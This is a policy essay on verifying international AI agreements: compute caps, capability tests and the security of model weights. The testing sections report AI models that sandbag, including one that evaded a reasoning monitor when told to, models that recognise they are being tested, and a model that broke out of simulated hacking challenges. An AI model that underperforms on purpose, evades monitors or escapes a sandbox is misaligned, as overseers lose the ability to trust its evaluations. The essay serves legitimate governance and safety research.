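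An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored data centres, though chips with tamper-resistant monitoring might later reduce the number of visits. In the monitored band, developers could use only approved training methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project.

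The cap is well below what current frontier models use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 66 times the cap.

Since the draft lets countries keep their chips, a government that abandoned the agreement could train a forbidden model quickly. In theory, 100,000 H100s can supply 270,000 chip-hours in less than three hours, and periodic inspections would be far too slow to catch this. Scher and colleagues say that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their chips and factories. They accept the shorter warning time to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and count on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout.

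### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability, thanks to better algorithms and better training data. If the amount they need falls by a factor r every year, then after t years a run at a cap C achieves as much as a run of

C × rᵗ

would achieve today. Estimates of r vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed, which leaves out some of the ways models improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation required for pre-training halved every 8.4 months. That corresponds to an r of about 2.7.

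Estimates that include recent models and post-training are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated r at 16 to 60, based on how little computation developers needed between 2023 and 2025 to match an existing capability. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that r is between 2 and 50.

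The table applies these rates to a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long after GPT-5's release a legal run could first match it.

| Source of the rate | r per year | Loosening after two years | Time to match GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.6 times | 8.9 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 | 7 times | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 100 times | 1.8 years |
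| MIRI, low figure | 16 | 256 times | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, high figure | 60 | 3,600 times | 1.0 year |

Epoch AI's best guess is that developers could match GPT-5 within the cap by about the middle of 2027. The guess is shaky, as Epoch AI admits, because companies often keep their training computation secret, few models are comparable over several years, and developers may train for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure capability.

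A cap on training compute might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If runs stopped growing, such innovations would contribute less. But the study extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, perhaps because of better data.

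Even a cap that loosens quickly slows AI development. The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency also triples each year, the combined growth is 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one, or 225-fold and ninefold after two years.

Delay still reduces the cap's advantage over procedures. In the earlier worked example, the two gave equal returns once the cap's validity fell from 0.5 to 0.4, although procedures can also lose validity as models change. If governments need five years to build the system that Harack and colleagues describe, a threshold written today would become about 140 times looser at a rate of 2.7 times a year, or 100,000 times looser at 10 times a year. Negotiators would do better to agree now on how to choose the threshold and set the number when monitoring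 begins.

### Capability from outside the training run

A developer can also have the model reason for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training computation. By that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, though each answer would cost much more. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

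One consolation, according to Barnett, is that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of computation per answer may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But they would then have to check how the chips are used to serve customers as well as to train models, which would expose more commercial and government secrets.

Developers can also get around the cap through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to a tenfold reduction in training computation when a developer reuses a model this way. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP might then count as 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the cap. To apply such a rule, inspectors would have to know where the training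 data came from, which they can't learn from chip-hours. They would need access to data and code, and the need for that kind of access also makes safety procedures hard to check.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated that nearly all the disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns he considered could run on consumer hardware. Small models may still take a great deal of computation to train, so a training cap could have prevented some of them, but it would not stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

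Apart from these problems of validity, distributed training can be hard to detect. Rahman finds that developers could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds by combining hardware at sites too small to require registration under those proposals. This is consistent with Seferis and Fist, whose method covers customers of cloud companies that report their activity.

### The launcher count of 1972

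The United States and the Soviet Union ran into a similar problem with nuclear missiles. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. Satellites could photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, so each side could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. The photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

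Both countries then fitted their missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By 1975 the United States had replaced the single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The navy installed Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each, on 31 submarines with 16 tubes apiece, for a total of roughly 5,000 warheads on 496 launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

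Outsiders can measure training FLOP, as they could count missile launchers, but the capability obtained from each FLOP can multiply, as the warheads on each launcher did. The freeze was still worth something because it kept the number of launchers roughly steady, and a compute cap would similarly stop the growth of training runs.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, addressed this problem by counting every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads seen in its tests. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads directly and let inspectors look under missiles' nose covers to count them. A compute treaty could copy the SALT II rule by assuming that every training run uses the most efficient known methods. But the SALT II rule relied on each country being able to watch the other's missile tests, and a developer may keep a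 better algorithm secret.

### Lower thresholds, research limits and chip registers

Scher and colleagues allow for lowering the threshold as methods improve, but they explain why this can't go on for long. If efficiency triples each year, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored has to shrink to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After two and a half years, even a single H100 would exceed it. At Epoch AI's rate, that would happen in about 14 months. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were feasible.

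Lowering the threshold would also raise inspection costs. In Shavit's sampling scheme, a threshold that fell by two-thirds each year would roughly triple the number of chip inspections each year. Puri found that common business and academic workloads, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computation than the harmful campaigns he studied, so a threshold low enough to stop those campaigns would also stop much ordinary work. Falling thresholds can therefore keep a cap effective for a few more years, but they are little use against small models.

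Limits on research would slow the software progress that lets legal training runs catch up with today's models. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies. Rahman, after corresponding with them, assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under their agreement. At that rate, a legal run would take about ten years to match GPT-5, instead of 4.2 years if software improved 2.7-fold a year. That is a large gain, but it depends on an assumption about a system that nobody has tried.

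Governments could also limit the computing power available for research. Inspectors inside companies could examine the jobs that use the most computation, as AI Frontiers suggests, although auditing how a company divides its computing power is a substantial task. Limits would work well if most advances depend on large experiments, but badly if they come from better data or from ideas that researchers can test on a few chips.

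Barnett expects research limits to be hard to verify. Researchers may move to countries outside the agreement, and states may refuse to open classified programmes even if they contain nothing forbidden. Interviews would also reveal less if AI systems did the research. So the third premise is more convincing for a cap combined with research limits than for a cap alone, but the combination takes much more effort to check. Some of that effort would go into reading code and questioning researchers, which is also how inspectors would check safety procedures.

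Tracking chips rather than sites is the best available way to deal with distributed training. Spreading a run over many places makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips in total, and a register that covers nearly all chips leaves too few unregistered ones for a secret run. Rahman would also register clusters by their memory, since training a large model takes a lot of memory, and would support the register with whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections. These measures don't stop training methods from improving, but they reduce the hardware available for using those methods in secret.

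The register would have to be very nearly complete to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If it covered 99.9% of a million H100s, the missing thousand could supply the 270,000 chip-hours needed to reach that cap in about 11 days, ignoring any efficiency lost by spreading them out. They would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A higher cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models from the start and leaves less room for algorithms to improve before models trained within the cap become dangerous.

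## Checking what models can do

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, would rather have limited what trained systems can do. A ceiling on tested abilities doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model gets the same score even if it took a tenth of the computation to train. It also catches models that gained their abilities through distillation. If the tests work, such a ceiling could have the highest validity of any rule considered so far. Capability evaluations are therefore the most promising case for the third premise, that limits have an advantage over procedures.

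Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes three tasks for inspectors: testing the model the developer actually uses, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and measuring everything the model can do. The first two are mostly engineering problems. The third is a scientific problem, and a government that wants to cheat can make it much harder.

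### Testing the right model in private

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the computer's owner. To test a model under a treaty, both governments would first approve the testing software. The developer would then load the encrypted weights, and the inspectors their encrypted questions. The chip would decrypt both inside the enclave, run the test and release only the score. It would also sign a hash of the weights and code, which inspectors could compare with signed hashes from the chips that later run the model for customers.

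This works better in theory than on current chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the enclave feature on Nvidia's H100 worked only on a single chip, while frontier models run on many at once. Nvidia had also not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, which the inspected government could attempt under a treaty because it would have the chips in its own buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable way to prove a match would take one to four years to develop.

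In the meantime, inspectors could repeat their tests on the developer's public service and compare the scores. But a public product can be weaker than the model behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. In Fable, the public one, safeguards pass queries on some risky topics to an older, less capable model. Mythos, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lacks some of those safeguards. Inspectors who tested only Fable would get the older model's answers on the risky topics they wanted to test.

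Keeping the questions secret is also difficult. Harack and colleagues describe a question set that tests whether a model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in the military of the country being tested. That country's government can protect itself by reading the questions first, but then it can also train its model to fail them. Neutral countries might review the questions for both sides, though Harack and colleagues leave the problem open.

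A trusted data centre, of the kind proposed for re-running training records, would give inspectors more freedom than an enclave. They could change their questions in response to the answers, examine the model's internal activity and train copies of it. This freedom would expose more of the developer's secrets, but the third task may require it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer can train a model to do this, or a model might do it without the developer intending it.

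Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. The researchers, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, split into two teams. The first prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the second had to work out which models were underperforming. The first team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second.

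The testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

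The same training worked much better for measuring ability than for exposing deception. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, which is why the testers still accused honest models of sandbagging. Under a treaty with a capability ceiling, inspectors would mainly need to know the highest score a model can reach, so they could use this method without deciding whether anyone had cheated.

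Training a model to restore hidden performance might not work as well against a government. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to defeat than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Their study used one team of testers and two sandbagging models, both built from Llama-3.3-70B. Training on other kinds of questions failed to restore performance, so inspectors need correct answers to the kind of task on which the model is underperforming. They may not have those answers if the hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

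Frontier models can also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI told the model to do badly, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system monitored Astra's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

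Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra already underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its own Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring, but monitors that miss most sandbagging in an experiment could also miss it in ordinary use.

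Safety training can also lower a model's score without any deception, because the model refuses to answer some of the questions. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts refusals as correct answers:

| Test | Score of an expert at about the 80th percentile | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
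| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

If a treaty required both safety training and capability tests, inspectors would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or an agreed method of correcting scores for refusals, like OpenAI's. Otherwise, a developer could get its model under the capability limit by training it to refuse more, and anyone who bypassed the refusals could still use the model's full capabilities.

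### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags without a password has to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

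Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they think about it while working. Some evidently do, as Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found when it tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had three days for the testing and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

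Anthropic's models show a similar trend. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs in the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction those choices changed, or by how much.

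Results differ on how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), tried something similar on openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic also saw only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5, although the model could largely distinguish tests from real use.

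Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went outside the challenge in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this explains the attacks.

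These results weaken tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do. If Astra hacks into a system, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the test. A test of hacking ability gives a wrong result only if the model recognises the test and holds back. Tests for loss of control depend on behaviour, so a model's awareness of being tested affects them directly. A treaty would need a rule for inconclusive results, which have already occurred. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

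### Abilities that appear after the test

Even an honest developer with an honest model may not know everything the model can do. Harack and colleagues note that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. OpenAI calls its own test results a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could all improve the same model's performance.

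Extra thinking time is a particular problem for inspectors because it can replace most of a model's training computation, by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate. Suppose inspectors test a model using $10 of computation per task. A government that later spends $10,000 per task may have a considerably more capable system, even though the weights and their hash are unchanged. A developer can also make the system more capable after the test by giving the model a code library or a specialised database, or by combining several models that each passed separately.

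Inspectors could reduce the gap by testing with generous budgets and good tools, and by repeating the tests every few months. A treaty could also forbid anyone to run the model with more computation per task than the inspectors used. Enforcing that limit would require monitoring how chips are used, which is much of the work of enforcing a compute cap.

### A state that wants a low score

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't show that the model lacks it. If a model breaks into a well-defended network, the inspectors know it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the inspectors may have used the wrong prompt, too little computation or too few tools.

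Developers now compete for high scores on most tests of ability and advertise the results. A treaty that capped capabilities would give them a reason to score low instead, so experience with today's tests is little guide to how well testing would work under such a treaty.

Suppose a treaty bars the use of any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. One government has a model that could score 70%, and trains it to score 45% unless the prompt contains a password. An honest government's model would also score 45%. Before the test, the inspectors think there is a 20% chance that the model in front of them has a password. With ordinary prompts they would bring out the hidden ability one time in ten, and by training a copy of the model they would do so eight times in ten. (These figures are invented.) If the model still scores 45%, the chance that it is hiding something is

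ordinary prompts: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

training a copy: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

A passing score barely reduces inspectors' suspicion when they test a model with ordinary prompts, but cuts it to about a quarter of what it was when they use training. The testing method also affects whether governments cheat. Under the deterrence condition that Parshall uses, an 80% chance of discovery deters a government that values the gain from cheating up to four times as much as it fears the penalty. A 10% chance deters a government only if it fears the penalty at least nine times as much as it values the gain.

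A treaty that relies on capability tests should give inspectors the right to train copies of the model, even though this exposes more secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also train small models with the developer's algorithm on known data, and use them to estimate how capable the large model ought to be. A model that scores far below the estimate would deserve a closer look. No such method is certain to work on every model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out a model's full ability.

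### Thresholds written in test scores

Negotiators would also have to choose a score that means "too dangerous", and AI models tend to outgrow tests quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At that average pace of 6.6 percentage points a month, the best score would go from 30%, below a ceiling of 50%, to 70% in about six months, which is less time than most governments need to ratify an amendment.

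Tests of dangerous abilities become saturated too, meaning the best models get nearly everything right. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. A future model ten times better at hacking would also score 100%. OpenAI has added newer tests and is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

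Saturation would be a problem only if the capability limit were in the wrong place, because developers would have to stop at a correct one. The right limit is hard to know in advance. Astra scores well above the expert mark in virology, and OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology as a precaution, but says laboratory studies may still change that conclusion. Governments that had made the expert mark a treaty limit would now have to either ban a model that may not be dangerous or raise the limit. If they raised it several times, the test would have no higher scores left to use as a limit.

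When models start scoring near the maximum on a test, a company can replace it within weeks, but two rival governments would have to agree on the new questions, a new ceiling and how it compares with the old one. Each would know which choice favoured its own models. The treaty could instead describe the forbidden ability in words. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A technical body could then update the tests without an amendment. A description would last longer than a fixed test, but it would give the body considerable discretion, and a government that disliked a verdict could dispute what the words mean.

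### Mandatory testing before release

The most prominent recent proposal for binding tests is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It calls for a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The government could block the release of any model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could belong to a public agency, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

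The power to block releases makes the proposal a capability limit as well as a procedure. The proposal also uses tests where they are strongest, because a model's demonstrated ability to help make a biological weapon is a good reason to block its release. But the threshold for testing, like a compute cap, misses small distilled models, and someone has to check the training computation that developers report.

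Amodei writes mainly about American law, and his proposal gives the government power over deployment. A company could still use a model for its own research before release, although automated research is one of the four risks. His November 2026 proposals would extend the government's power to risky training. Under a treaty, each government would have to open its models to testers that its rival trusts, and accept that a foreign veto might keep a product off the market. Even the domestic version faces resistance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* says Anthropic's ideas go far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, and predicts that critics will accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

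### A few models or hundreds of data centres

Testing frontier models seems to require fewer people than inspecting data centres, because there are far fewer models. Suppose ten developers in the United States and China each release two major models a year, and a team of ten spends four weeks testing each model. That comes to 1,600 person-hours per model, over 30 times what Taylor and colleagues' testers had, and 32,000 person-hours a year in total, or the work of about 20 people. Visiting 500 large data centres four times a year, at the IAEA's average of roughly five days per activity, would take 10,000 days in the field. That would require 100 inspectors if each can spend 100 days a year in the field.

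The comparison depends heavily on how often models change. If each developer updated its model every month and every update needed a full test, testing would require 120 people instead of 20. They would also have to be machine-learning researchers, who are much harder for governments to hire than people who can count chips. Those researchers could otherwise be reviewing safety procedures.

Suppose, on the scale of the earlier worked example, that a ceiling on tested abilities has a validity of 0.7 and requires 30 units, half as much as the compute cap. It would match the cap's return of 0.0025 if testing raised compliance by only 11 percentage points. That increase seems achievable with companies that submit their real models and let testers train copies, and the third premise probably holds for them. Inspectors might not achieve it with a government that prepares its models to underperform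 on the tests.

Inspectors have to know that a model exists before they can test it. A government could submit a modest model for evaluation and keep a stronger one secret. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence agencies might notice if a country used a far more capable system across its economy or armed forces, but that its use for AI research or cyber operations would be much harder to detect.

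## Checking that model weights are secure

A developer can give a model safety training, submit it for testing and block dangerous requests, but none of this constrains someone who steals the weights. The thief can retrain a copy so it no longer refuses anything and run it on chips that no inspector has seen. Theft is also much cheaper than training. In its report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words.

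Weight security matters most under rules that let a developer build a dangerous model on certain conditions, such as keeping it from the public. Theft does less damage under a compute cap, because if every country keeps to the same cap, the best model a government can steal is one it could legally have trained itself.

In the earlier worked example, verified safety procedures provided 0.06 of assurance if the weights were certain to stay secure, and 0.03 if the chance of that was 0.5. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.8 would add 0.018 (0.06 × 0.3) and strengthen any other rule that works only while the developer controls the model. But every developer with a similar model has to keep its weights secure. If there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so for a year, the chance that all five succeed is 59% (0.9⁵).

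### RAND's five levels

The usual vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND's report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 kinds of attack, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic protections that most technology companies have |
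| 2 | Outsiders using common methods | Industry best practice everywhere, with outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

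The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels, like safety training, have therefore been only partly validated.

Security is easier to test than safety training, though. A developer can pay skilled people to try to break in, which is called a penetration test. A successful break-in shows that the protections failed, and an unsuccessful attempt is some evidence that they work, although a hostile government could have more time, money and skill than the testers.

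### Where developers stand, and what level 5 would cost

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said that neither fully meets even that level (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own August risk report, Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks as outside the scope of its current safeguards, and says that no frontier developer can stop them.

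Less capable groups have also gained access they should not have had. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The incident shows that a developer's security depends partly on its suppliers, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September using Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says this was part of a bug-hunting programme.

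RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They designed the requirements to counter an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

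Much of the work of securing model weights has to start years in advance. Developers would need specially constructed buildings, and chips with security features that manufacturers take years to develop. They would also have to vet staff in ways that may be impossible without government help. There seems to be no public estimate of what this would cost a developer.

The loss of speed could matter more to developers than the expense. Under the draft standard, systems holding the most sensitive weights are kept in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves are made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably not reach level 5 on their present path before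 AI can automate AI research, which is when a stolen model would be especially valuable.

### What an inspector could check

Nuclear inspectors can notice that plutonium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. RAND also notes that most advanced attackers go undetected for years. Inspectors therefore have to check how the weights are protected instead of looking for losses.

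| Subject | What inspectors would establish | What the inspected side reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Whether guards, locks and entry logs cover every place that holds weights | Where the weights are |
| Outgoing data | Whether hardware limits how much data can leave | Network layout and capacity |
| Staff vetting | How many people can reach the weights, how the developer vetted them, and whether sensitive actions need two people | Who the key staff are |
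| Authorised penetration tests | Who tested the system, how much time and access they had, and whether the developer fixed what they found | The flaws, if inspectors see the full results |

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. As released, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 0.7 terabytes, or roughly one byte each. Copying them through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second would take about 11 weeks, but the same connection could carry 50 two-kilobyte answers every second. That may be enough for a team of researchers, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more capacity. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously hamper legitimate work.

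Inspectors would have to cover all four subjects, because strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent network security, for example, is little help if an employee can walk out with a copy of the weights.

### Inspecting a rival

A government wants its own weights to be secure, but it may gain from a rival's weak security. If its inspectors find a flaw in the rival's protections, they have also found a way to get at the weights, and they can either report the flaw or keep quiet about it.

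Governments already decide whether to disclose newly discovered flaws in ordinary software or keep them for their own use. The United States has a formal process for making this decision. Chinese law requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the company responsible, and RAND cites reports that the state then exploits some of these flaws.

Suppose an inspecting government finds a flaw in a rival's security. In this invented example, it would gain 10 by stealing the rival's model and lose 50 if criminals stole it. It does better to report the flaw if criminals would otherwise have more than a 20% chance (10/50) of exploiting it. If a criminal group has a 40% chance, staying silent brings an expected loss of 20 for a gain of 10, so the government reports the flaw. If only an intelligence agency is likely to manage it, and criminals have a 2% chance, the expected loss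 is just 1, so the government keeps the flaw to itself.

So a rival's inspectors are least likely to report the flaws that levels 4 and 5 are supposed to remove. The inspected government can foresee this and will probably refuse to let them look. All inspection trades some security for transparency, but here the evidence that would reassure the inspectors is nearly the same as the information they would need to steal the weights. The visits themselves would also weaken security. Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five clearances could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and a foreign inspector would almost certainly not qualify.

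For weight security, the third premise looks wrong, at least if it means foreign inspection at levels 4 and 5. Such inspection would reveal very sensitive information, and it would do little to raise compliance because each government already wants to keep its rival out.

The two governments' interests are much closer on criminals and terrorists. Neither Washington nor Beijing benefits if a terrorist group obtains a model that helps it make a biological weapon, wherever the model came from. That gives them a reason to agree on protections up to about level 3 and to warn each other about criminal groups that try to steal weights.

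### Common standards with national checks

The governments could agree on a security standard and let each one check its own developers. A government that enforces the standard loosely mainly exposes its own developers' models to theft by rivals, so it has a reason to check them properly. Self-checks would be worth little for a compute cap, because the government itself may want to cheat.

Companies have a weaker incentive than their governments to secure model weights. A company that invests in security pays the full expense and develops more slowly, while much of the benefit goes to the public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now presents level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, on the grounds that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A national inspectorate could require the same level of every developer in the country.

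Negotiators could start from existing material. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element of 12 companies' published policies. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is mainly about protecting models from tampering, proposes voluntary American standards based on RAND's security levels. But none of those 12 companies is Chinese, and the draft for level 5 builds on American government standards, so China might want to negotiate a new text.

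Each government could then send the other a short certificate for each developer, stating the level tested, the date, and whether the developer fixed all serious flaws by a deadline, without describing the flaws. The other government could not confirm the certificate, so it would provide little assurance. A government might be tempted to issue a false one if it had decided that level 4 would slow its developers too much.

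I expect self-checks to be good enough up to level 3, where both governments want the same thing and neither gains much by lying. Above that level, the main attacker is often the rival, which has little reason to demand better protection against its own spies. The rival may still worry about theft by a third country, but a certificate would offer only weak reassurance.

### Security without an agreement

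A government can also secure its developers' weights without consulting other countries. Amodei proposes that American law require strong protection of weights, and says that developers should run regular penetration tests and work with the government against major attackers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should be required to do much more. Passing such a law would take effort in Congress but would not require concessions from China.

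*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that if very strong weight security and controls on chip exports preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier development through domestic law, and an international agreement might be unnecessary for a time.

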